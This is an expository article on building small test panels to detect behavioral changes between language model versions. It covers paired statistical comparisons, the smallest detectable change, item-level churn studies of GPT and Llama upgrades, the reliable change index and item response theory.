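# Choosing small task batteries that detect behavioral change between model versions

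## What a monitoring panel is and what counts as a change

A monitoring panel is a small set of test tasks that an evaluator runs on every new version of a language model to find out whether its behavior has changed. Software developers do something similar, called regression testing, when they rerun old tests before shipping an update to see whether anything that used to work has broken. This is harder with language models because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and an update aimed at one skill can alter others.

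Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names, that businesses fine-tune them (train them further on examples of their own), and that training pipelines increasingly train models on their own filtered output. Each of these practices alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and so may change behavior that has little to do with the task that motivated the update. Customers often cannot opt out, because vendors retire old models on a published schedule, as Xu and Wu (2026) note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, and software built on a retired model has to move to its successor.

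Rerunning a full benchmark on every new version of an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, can take days and cost a lot of money. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. At list prices, one pass cost about $285 for the cheapest model and about $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Older agent benchmarks cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $163 for one run of 50 software-repair tasks. But teams usually re-evaluate after each change to the model, the prompt or the scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and manages its memory), and *EarlyEval* (2026) warns that with dozens of such runs, frequent evaluation costs more than many budgets allow. Cost can also make results less reliable by limiting repeat runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents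 that operate a computer, ran each model only once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark on which a run can cost thousands of dollars.

Some tests are cheap enough that there is little reason to limit the panel to a handful of items. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) reran fixed sets of short prompts at a median cost of three cents per model.

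### The vocabulary

An *item* is one test task and its scoring rule, which is usually pass or fail. A panel's items come from a larger pool called the *item bank*, which may be one full benchmark or several combined.

A *version* is whatever the evaluator queries: a release, a dated snapshot, or a served configuration with its settings and surrounding software. The definition includes settings because testing only one can miss a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the default setting, the model's answers looked normal until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The definition includes surrounding software because it may also affect behavior. In a small test by Parikh, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with a user's false claim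 without flagging it in three of six replies under one agent program and in six of six under another.

Answers vary from run to run, so a single run of an item gives little information. A *repeat* is one of several independent runs of the same item on the same version, and the *pass probability* is the chance that the version passes the item on any one run. Seven passes in ten repeats suggest a pass probability of about 0.7, though the true figure could easily be 0.6 or 0.8.

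An evaluator who uses a panel can go wrong in two ways. A *missed change* is silence when behavior did change. A *false alarm* is a signal when it did not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the problem as a statistical test of "same model" against "changed model" and seeks to minimize the sum

P(alarm | no change) + P(silence | change)

while keeping the number of queries low. Adding more items, or lowering the threshold for an alarm, cuts missed changes but can raise false alarms. False alarms are the easier error to check. Kaplan compares two independent samples of one unchanged model, and whatever difference appears is noise. To measure missed changes, an evaluator needs a version known to have changed, which is why Kaplan also produced drift on purpose.

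### Announced releases and silent changes

Evaluators do not always know when there is a change to test for. Customers request a hosted model by name, and that name may refer to one fixed snapshot or be an alias that the provider points to new models as they come out. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and found that all offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months, but it documented those releases, so customers could have learned of them from the notes. Abraham and Bucknall reserve the term *silent update* for a change in user-facing behavior that the provider does not disclose. A new safety filter, system prompt or routing rule can cause such a change even if the model stays the same.

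After an announced release, the evaluator can run the old and new versions side by side, as long as the old one is still available. To detect silent changes, the evaluator has to run the panel on a schedule and keep the old answers, because the earlier version may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change.

### Three jobs for a subset

Most research on small test sets has studied how well a subset can stand in for a full benchmark, either to estimate a model's full score or to rank many models, rather than how well it detects change. A subset that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

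To estimate a full score, the subset has to match the difficulty of the whole benchmark or come with a formula that corrects for the difference. Ranking is less demanding because the subset only has to preserve the order. Ndzomga measured both on eight agent benchmarks. With the best selection method in each setting, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The share of variation in full scores that the subset predicted fell from 0.90 to 0.65 for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, and to 0.54 under random splits of the agents. If a new scaffold raises every agent's score by a similar amount, the predicted scores will be wrong but the predicted order will still be right.

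However, a high rank correlation across dozens of models is weak evidence that a subset will correctly order two models with similar scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of benchmark compression, warns that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse close models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest difference in full score at which a subset orders two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten items, no selection method reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Ordering similar models often took 250 items, and at that size random selection did about as well as the more sophisticated methods. Successive versions tend to be similar, and in the GPT upgrades that Xu and Wu studied, benchmark averages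 moved by 1.4 to 7.3 points.

To detect change, a panel needs items whose pass probability shifts when behavior changes. The items need to cover the kinds of behavior that might change, with enough repeats to distinguish a change from noise. The evaluator doesn't need the full score or to know which version is better. A panel can easily miss some kinds of behavior. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that a partial run can save cost "while observing the wrong task groups". The measure that Yauney and colleagues propose comes closest to change detection, but it treats the difference in full score as the ground truth, so it can't detect a change in behavior that leaves the full score the same.

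### Four kinds of change

Behavior can change without changing the average score. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) lists three item-level patterns that could all produce the same average gain: a small improvement on every item, a large improvement on a minority of items, or improvements and deteriorations that mostly offset each other. A fourth kind of change is one that the scoring rule does not record. The table shows invented pass probabilities for six items under an old version and four possible successors.

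| Item | Old version | Uniform shift | Confined to coding | Gains and losses cancel | Not recorded by scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, arithmetic | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2, arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3, arithmetic | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4, coding | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5, coding | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 6, coding | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
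| **Average** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Words per answer** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

The uniform shift and the coding loss give the same average, but a customer who never asks for code would notice only the uniform shift. The average does not change in the last two columns. *Churn*, the share of items whose pass probability reliably rose or fell, separates these cases better. It is six in six for the uniform shift, three in six for the coding loss, four in six where gains and losses cancel, and zero where only the length changed.

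Now suppose the budget allows two items. The average of items 1 and 6 equals the full average in every column, so an evaluator who looks only at that average will see no change when gains and losses cancel. Items 1 and 5 estimate the full average poorly. They put the old version at 0.70 and show a 30-point fall in the cancelling case, where the full average stays the same. But they are better at detecting change, because their average moves in all three cases where any pass probability moved. Items 1 and 2 contain no coding, so they would miss the coding loss however many repeats the evaluator ran.

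Comparisons of real model versions show each of these difficulties. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of safety-related behavior, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them while the overall score stayed steady. Xu and Wu found both reliable gains and reliable losses in each of their nine comparisons, which covered three GPT versions and three benchmarks. In their data, the size of one change also depended on the scoring rule. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under a looser rule that allows for differences in surface formatting. The average request on that test also used 36 percent more tokens, the units of text by which vendors bill, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

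The evaluator therefore partly determines what goes unrecorded. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. This measure detects when a new version starts refusing requests that the old one answered, but not when its answers get worse. *RADE* also notes that a nonzero value is not in itself a failure. The update may have improved those outcomes, so someone has to review them.

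### The GPT-4 drift study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure change between versions, shows how much the result depends on the choice of items. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to decide whether a given number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

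*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out a flaw in the first version of the study, which was that all 500 test numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not show that a number was composite. The March GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Both were mostly guessing. Because the original test contained only primes, the change in default answer looked like the loss of an ability. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that behavior had changed on certain prompts.

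Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites, so the objection that every number was prime no longer applies. The fall from 84 to 51 percent comes from this revision. The diagnosis still holds for June, when GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7, an addition error). It got nearly every composite right but only about 2 percent of the primes, so its accuracy was close to the 50 percent that a constant answer would have scored.

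The March figure is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent on such a set, which is close to the March figure, though this may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound. But results on easy composites can't show whether the model was reasoning or guessing, and its answers on the hard ones that Narayanan and Kapoor used suggest guessing.

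Other results in the study fit the remaining kinds of change. The average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version stopped writing out its steps, a change that accuracy does not measure. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code, the share rose between versions, from 52 to 70 percent. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, while 12.2 percent of its answers changed, some for the better, some for the worse, and some no doubt by chance.

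The all-prime set immediately detected that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but it could not show whether the model had lost an ability or changed a habit. A balanced set can hide the change if only the average is compared. On the 500 primes and 500 hard composites together, a version that always says "prime" and one that always says "composite" both score 50 percent, even though they disagree on every item. A panel should therefore include items on which each likely default answer is wrong, and the evaluator should compare the versions on each group of items before pooling the results. Asking some items in a second wording helps to distinguish a lost ability from a changed habit, though both count as a change for a customer whose software has just stopped working.

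## Telling real change from sampling noise

Suppose an item has a pass probability of 0.7 under both the old version and the new one. If an evaluator runs it once on each, the two results will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), although nothing has changed. Single runs can also easily miss a real change. If the pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the two results will still agree 58 percent of the time.

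One run per version can never show that a particular item changed. Even an item that goes from always failing to always passing needs four runs on each version to reach the conventional 5 percent significance level. With three runs on each and three passes in all, chance alone would put all three passes on the same version one time in ten. Smaller shifts take far more runs. Detecting a rise in pass rate from 0.5 to 0.7 four times out of five takes about 90 runs on each version.

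Some evaluators try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses one such answer per version to count *negative flips*, items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. But even at temperature zero, results are not fully repeatable. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changing at most the serving software or the hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of results flipped, because tiny rounding errors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. A zero-temperature answer can also hide a real change. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but it is still the most probable answer, the item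 passes both times.

Another reason to leave the temperature alone is that lowering it can turn noise within items into differences between items (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed this on a code-reasoning test. Repeats contributed more noise than the choice of items at temperature 0.8 and less at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Some models, including the three GPT versions that Xu and Wu compared, do not accept a temperature setting.

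### Giving both versions the same items

Items usually differ in difficulty far more than successive versions differ in skill. If the old version takes one random set of 100 items and the new version takes another, one set may be easier. A *paired comparison* gives both versions the same items and subtracts the results item by item, so difficulty cancels out.

A paired analysis takes no extra work and needs far fewer items than an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many items. The gap grows as the two versions become more alike. Kübler and colleagues consider a model with about 50 percent accuracy and a compressed copy that differs from it on 10 percent of items. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate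 the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) by a factor of about 2.2.

For pass-or-fail results with one run per version, the standard paired analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so a large surplus of losses is evidence of a decline. Kübler and colleagues used this test on 20,282 items to flag a drop of 0.3 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the result is marginal. Their rule raises an alarm if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gives a p-value below 0.05, and the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Such a rule can produce false alarms up to 15 percent of the time, though their simulations gave a lower rate.

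McNemar's test can't detect a change in which gains and losses balance. One compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the original on 8.7 percent of items, at least three times the rate in the harmless reruns, while its accuracy stayed the same. Kübler and colleagues see no accuracy problem in this copy, and they argue that flips can't be tested in a principled way because reruns produce them too. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is catching a loss of quality. An evaluator who wants to detect any change can get a baseline by running the old version against itself, as Kaplan did.

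### The smallest change a panel can detect

Suppose a panel has *n* items and the evaluator runs each one *K* times on each version. The average paired difference then has the variance

τ²/n + 2v/(nK)

Here τ² is the variance of the true changes across items, which is zero if every pass probability moved by the same amount. The quantity v is the average noise variance of a single run. For one item it equals p(1 − p), where p is the pass probability, so it is largest at 0.5 and is zero for items that always pass or always fail. The factor of 2 appears because both versions are noisy. Repeats shrink only the second term. The first remains because the items are a sample, and another *n* items would have changed by different amounts. Miller gives the general form, in which the two versions may have different noise and different numbers of repeats.

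The standard error is the square root of this variance. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the evaluator raises an alarm only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Adding another 0.84 standard errors brings the detection rate to 80 percent, so

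smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(τ²/n + 2v/(nK))

A difference can be statistically significant even when the test is too small to detect it reliably. Kotawala gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on a test of 10,042 questions. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), but reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions.

The table applies the formula with v = 0.10 and τ = 0.2. The last column leaves out τ², which is correct if the evaluator cares only about the items in the panel.

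| Items | Repeats | Runs per version | Detectable change, items like these | Detectable change, these items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 13.7 points | 12.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.6 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |

These limits are large compared with the changes that upgrades bring. Xu and Wu measured nine average changes, and only one, at 7.3 points, was above 4.3. An evaluator using one run of 100 items would probably have missed all nine.

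v and τ vary between benchmarks. A quick check is to compare τ² + 2v with the share of items on which the two versions disagree, since the two are roughly equal when each version is run once and the average change is small. In the example, that share is 24 percent. When Xu and Wu drew one run per item from their data, the versions disagreed on 15 percent of items, which would lower the limit for 100 items and one repeat from 13.7 to about 10.7 points.

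Two mistakes make a panel look more sensitive than it is. The first is counting related items as independent. Questions about the same passage tend to pass or fail together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. A panel of ten variants of each of ten tasks may be little better than a panel of ten items. The second is adapting a sample-size calculator meant for unpaired comparisons. In Kotawala's example, three of five common formulas and tools gave a sample size of about 515 items when the correct size was 1,028, because a plausible-looking correction for pairing leaves out the noise of one of the two models.

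### More items or more repeats

If the total number of runs is fixed, nK is constant and so is the second term of the variance. Spreading the runs over more items shrinks the first term. A new item is therefore at least as good as a repeat for estimating the average change, provided that the item bank has one left and it takes no more resources to run. In the table, 1,000 runs can detect a change of 4.3 points when spread over 1,000 items and 6.9 points when concentrated on 100.

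*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested repeated runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding new items and, when those ran out, new wordings of the prompt. That result is for estimating scores, not changes between versions. Repeats usually waste less when comparing two versions, because the variation in difficulty between items, which fully affects a score, mostly cancels in a paired comparison.

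Once all the available items are in use, adding repeats is worthwhile until 2v/K falls well below τ². The two are equal at five repeats in the example above. τ is smaller for closer versions, so more repeats are worthwhile when comparing them. Wang compared two training runs of a coding model that started from the same checkpoint. The noise from single runs was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of items, so it would take about 36 repeats to make them equal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50 percent must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

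Whether to include τ², the variation between items, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy generalized to similar questions. Wang argues that most evaluators want the second and should include the variation between items. That is right for a claim such as "the new version is four points worse at coding". But a monitoring panel is often used only to show that the new version behaves differently at all, and a difference on these particular items that noise can't explain is enough for that. In that case, the last column of the table applies, and 100 items run ten times each do as well as 1,000 items run once.

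Repeats matter most when gains and losses cancel. Take the same values again, but suppose the average change is zero. With one run per version, two identical versions would disagree on about 20 percent of items, and two versions that differ would disagree on about 24 percent. Nobody could tell these rates apart on a panel of 100 items, even knowing the 20 percent baseline. With ten repeats per version, the average squared difference between an item's two observed pass rates would be 0.02 if nothing had changed and 0.06 if the underlying pass rates had changed, a gap that is easy to detect. The repeats also supply the baseline, because they show how much each version varies from run to run.

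An evaluator without enough runs to repeat the whole panel can repeat a random part of it. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had a budget of 1,100 runs for 880 coding tasks. They ran every task once, repeated a random quarter of them, and used how often the two runs disagreed to set the margin of error for the model's score. The resulting intervals were a median of 30.6 percent narrower than those from runs picked at random. Without repeat runs, the evaluator has to report a wide interval even for a perfectly consistent model, because single runs of an erratic model could look the same.

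### Item-level change in three GPT upgrades

Xu and Wu have made the most thorough measurement of churn in commercial models so far. Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 135,000 requests, and changed only the model name. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks from eleven candidates because the models passed many of their items only some of the time, so churn on an ordinary workload may well be lower.

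An item counted as reliably changed if it met two conditions. First, the difference in passes between the two versions had to be significant on Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven. At the 5 percent level, up to 25 of 500 unchanged items could pass this test by chance, so Xu and Wu applied a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the flagged items at or below 5 percent. Second, the observed pass rate had to change by at least 20 points. An item counted as practically equivalent if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded a change that large, and inconclusive otherwise.

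| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Churn | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
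| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% | 21.7% |

Of the 2,700 comparisons (900 items across three upgrades), 457 showed reliable changes. The average score change was a poor guide to how many items changed. On IFBench, the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol lowered the average score by only 2 points, but 24 percent of the items changed. On Omni-MATH, 23 and 24 percent of items changed in the two successive upgrades but only 15 percent in the direct one, so some items evidently changed and then changed back.

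To check their method against noise, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 runs of each item from the two versions, shuffled the version labels, and repeated the whole classification 1,000 times. In at least 95 percent of the shuffles, no item counted as changed. Their conclusion that every reliable change in the table lies above the noise floor is a little too strong. When no item has changed, their correction already keeps the chance of any false discovery to about 5 percent, so most shuffles should flag nothing. When many items have changed, the same correction allows up to about 5 percent of the flagged items to be false, or roughly 23 of the 457, though the 20-point threshold probably keeps the number lower. Xu and Wu also tested the models one after another and did not rerun any of them later, so a change in the service during the two weeks of testing would look like a difference between versions.

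The bigger error is probably that the table understates the share of items that changed. With 50 repeats, a shift from 0.5 to 0.7 reaches significance only about half the time, even before the correction for multiple tests. Lowering the minimum effect from 20 to 10 points added at most 2 percentage points to churn in any row, because few of the smaller shifts were significant.

Xu and Wu also simulated a single run by drawing one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 produced no flip, 207 flipped in the right direction and 18 in the wrong one. There were 396 flips in total, so only about half matched a reliable change and its direction. The average changes were also off. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the single draws gave a gain of 7.7 points on IFBench, compared with 1.9 in the full data. For the move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, they gave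 a gain of 0.3 points instead of a loss of 2.0.

Repeating the runs does not show whether a change depends on the scoring rule. The looser IFBench rule, which allows differences in formatting, adds 6.3 points to GPT-5.4's score, 5.1 to GPT-5.5's and 9.0 to Sol's. Under this rule, the 2.0-point loss between GPT-5.4 and Sol becomes a gain of about 0.7. Both scores are valid, because the loss is a real problem for a customer whose software parses the output but may not matter to one whose staff read the answers.

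The prompt can matter as much. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how well documents match search queries. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8 percent with one established prompt and 11.5 percent with another.

### The reliable change index

Cacioli measured churn with a tool from clinical psychology. Therapists use the *reliable change index* to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli put benchmark items in the place of patients:

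RCI = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / S

S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SEM is the standard error of measurement, SD is the spread of pass rates across items, and r is the reliability of those rates. Cacioli estimated r by splitting the repeats into random halves and correlating the results. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The study used 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and ten repeats at temperature 0.7. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a minor update, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, a change of generation. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen, and churn was 21 percent and 28 percent, respectively. However, the paper is inconsistent about Llama. The 21 percent corresponds to 426 changed items, but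 the gains and losses reported elsewhere add up to 591, which would make churn 30 percent.

Cacioli also had zero-temperature results for the Llama pair, with one run per version. These showed no change on 179 (42 percent) of the 425 items that the index classed as reliably changed, not far from the 51 percent in Xu and Wu's data. Of the 329 items that single runs flagged as changed, 83 were unchanged according to the index. That is 25 percent of the flagged items but about 5 percent of the unchanged ones, so Cacioli misdescribes the result in writing that single runs "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items".

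All of this relies on the index to separate change from noise, which it does poorly with ten repeats. The same S applies to every item, although an item with a pass probability of 0.5 is far noisier than one that always passes. The many items that always pass or always fail lower S, so under the published cut-offs (0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen), a shift of two passes in ten counts as reliable. An unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.5 shifts at least that far about half the time. Cacioli considers the single S conservative because calculating S separately by difficulty flagged even more items, but it is clearly too lenient for items of middling difficulty.

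Most of the churn would remain under a stricter rule that counted only items whose results changed by at least four passes out of ten. An unchanged item shows a difference that large at most about 12 percent of the time. Of the items Cacioli counted as changed, 71 percent for Llama and 84 percent for Qwen meet the stricter rule, which gives churn of roughly 15 percent for Llama and 24 percent for Qwen.

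Cacioli left out items that always passed or always failed under both versions, which removed 52 percent of the items for Llama and 67 percent for Qwen. Churn among the remaining items was 86 percent for Qwen, but removing stable items necessarily raises that percentage. The figures for all 2,000 items are the ones to compare with other studies.

Cacioli's check against chance has a different problem. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and compared the real counts of gains and losses with the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. Qwen's 306 gains exceeded the cut-off of 299 but its 254 losses did not, so Cacioli concludes that chance could have produced that many losses. However, 299 is almost exactly the 95th percentile for heads in 560 coin tosses, and 560 is the number of Qwen items that changed. The shuffle seems to have swapped the two versions' results for whole items,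 which turns gains into losses but leaves the number of changes the same. If so, it tested whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the losses were real. Qwen's gains and losses could not both have exceeded 299, because they add up to 560. For Llama, both did exceed the cut-off, apparently because the observed counts add up to 591 while the cut-off of 229 fits a total of 426. Xu and Wu avoided this problem by shuffling individual runs within each item, which shows how much apparent change noise creates.

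Some of the measured change may also be regression to the mean. Among Llama items with a pass rate of 0.2 or less under the old version, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those at 0.8 or more, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an item near zero has little room to fall. Part is luck, since some items that passed nine times in ten under the old version would have passed less often on a rerun, even without an update. Cacioli accepts this but notes that regression can't explain why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law. That is a fair argument that some of the change is real, though it doesn't establish how much.

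Regression to the mean can also mislead an evaluator who builds a panel from items that the old version passed. Suppose every candidate item has a pass probability of 0.8, and the evaluator keeps the ones that the old version passed on a single run. The old version scored 100 percent on those items, but it would score about 80 percent if it took them again. A new version with identical behavior would therefore appear to have lost about 20 points. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the items from one set of runs and then measuring the old version again on new runs.

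## Item response theory and the data needed to fit it

An evaluator who chooses a panel before the next model version exists has to rely on how earlier models did on the same items. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, uses these results to estimate the ability of each test taker, here a language model, and the properties of each item.

The records form a *response matrix*, with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a pass or a fail. Public leaderboards are a good source of these records. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) built a matrix of 83,000 results from 166 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Some cells can be empty, because IRT does not require every model to take every item.

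### The Rasch model

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent of the time when it is one unit lower.

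Item response theory is useful when models take different items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, calibrated 22 datasets on 172 models, then scored held-out models on easy and hard subsets of 100 questions. Ability estimates from both kinds were consistent with the estimate from the whole dataset, while plain averages were often far off.

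When all models take the same items, the Rasch ability is the number of passes on another scale. Truong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two on one dataset of toxic comments. A Rasch score therefore adds nothing for a fixed panel that every version takes in full, though the estimated difficulties can still help in choosing the panel's items.

### Discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, lets items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones:

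P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

The discrimination a sets the steepness of the curve. If a is 2, a model one unit below the item's difficulty passes 12 percent of the time and a model one unit above passes 88 percent. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38 and 62 percent, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

Two models that pass the same number of items can now have different estimated abilities. In this invented example, each model passes two items out of three.

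| | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2.0 | 0 | pass | fail |
| Item 2 | 1.0 | −1 | pass | pass |
| Item 3 | 0.5 | 1 | fail | pass |
| **Ability, Rasch (all a = 1)** | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Ability, 2PL** | | | 1.21 | −0.34 |

The most likely ability under the 2PL is the one at which the expected score equals the observed score, with each item weighted by its discrimination:

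Σ aⱼxⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed, and Pⱼ(θ) is the pass probability at ability θ. Model A has a weighted score of 2 + 1 = 3, and model B has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Difficulty does not affect the weights, so B gets no extra credit for passing the hardest item. This is because a model at B's estimated ability would pass item 3 about a third of the time anyway. Three answers are far too few to show that A is better, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.75, which is larger than the difference.

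The same thing happens with real models. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had 245 and 247 correct answers out of 337, but their fitted abilities were almost one standard deviation apart. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that models derived from Mistral had different estimated abilities from other models with similar average scores on questions about government and politics. The difference nearly vanished when they weighted the averages by discrimination. As they point out, the estimation method guarantees this, so it is not independent evidence that the abilities are right.

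Estimated ability can thus change when the pass rate does not, but it is still a kind of average. If a new version passes one item the old version failed and fails another the old version passed, and both items have the same discrimination, its estimated ability does not change.

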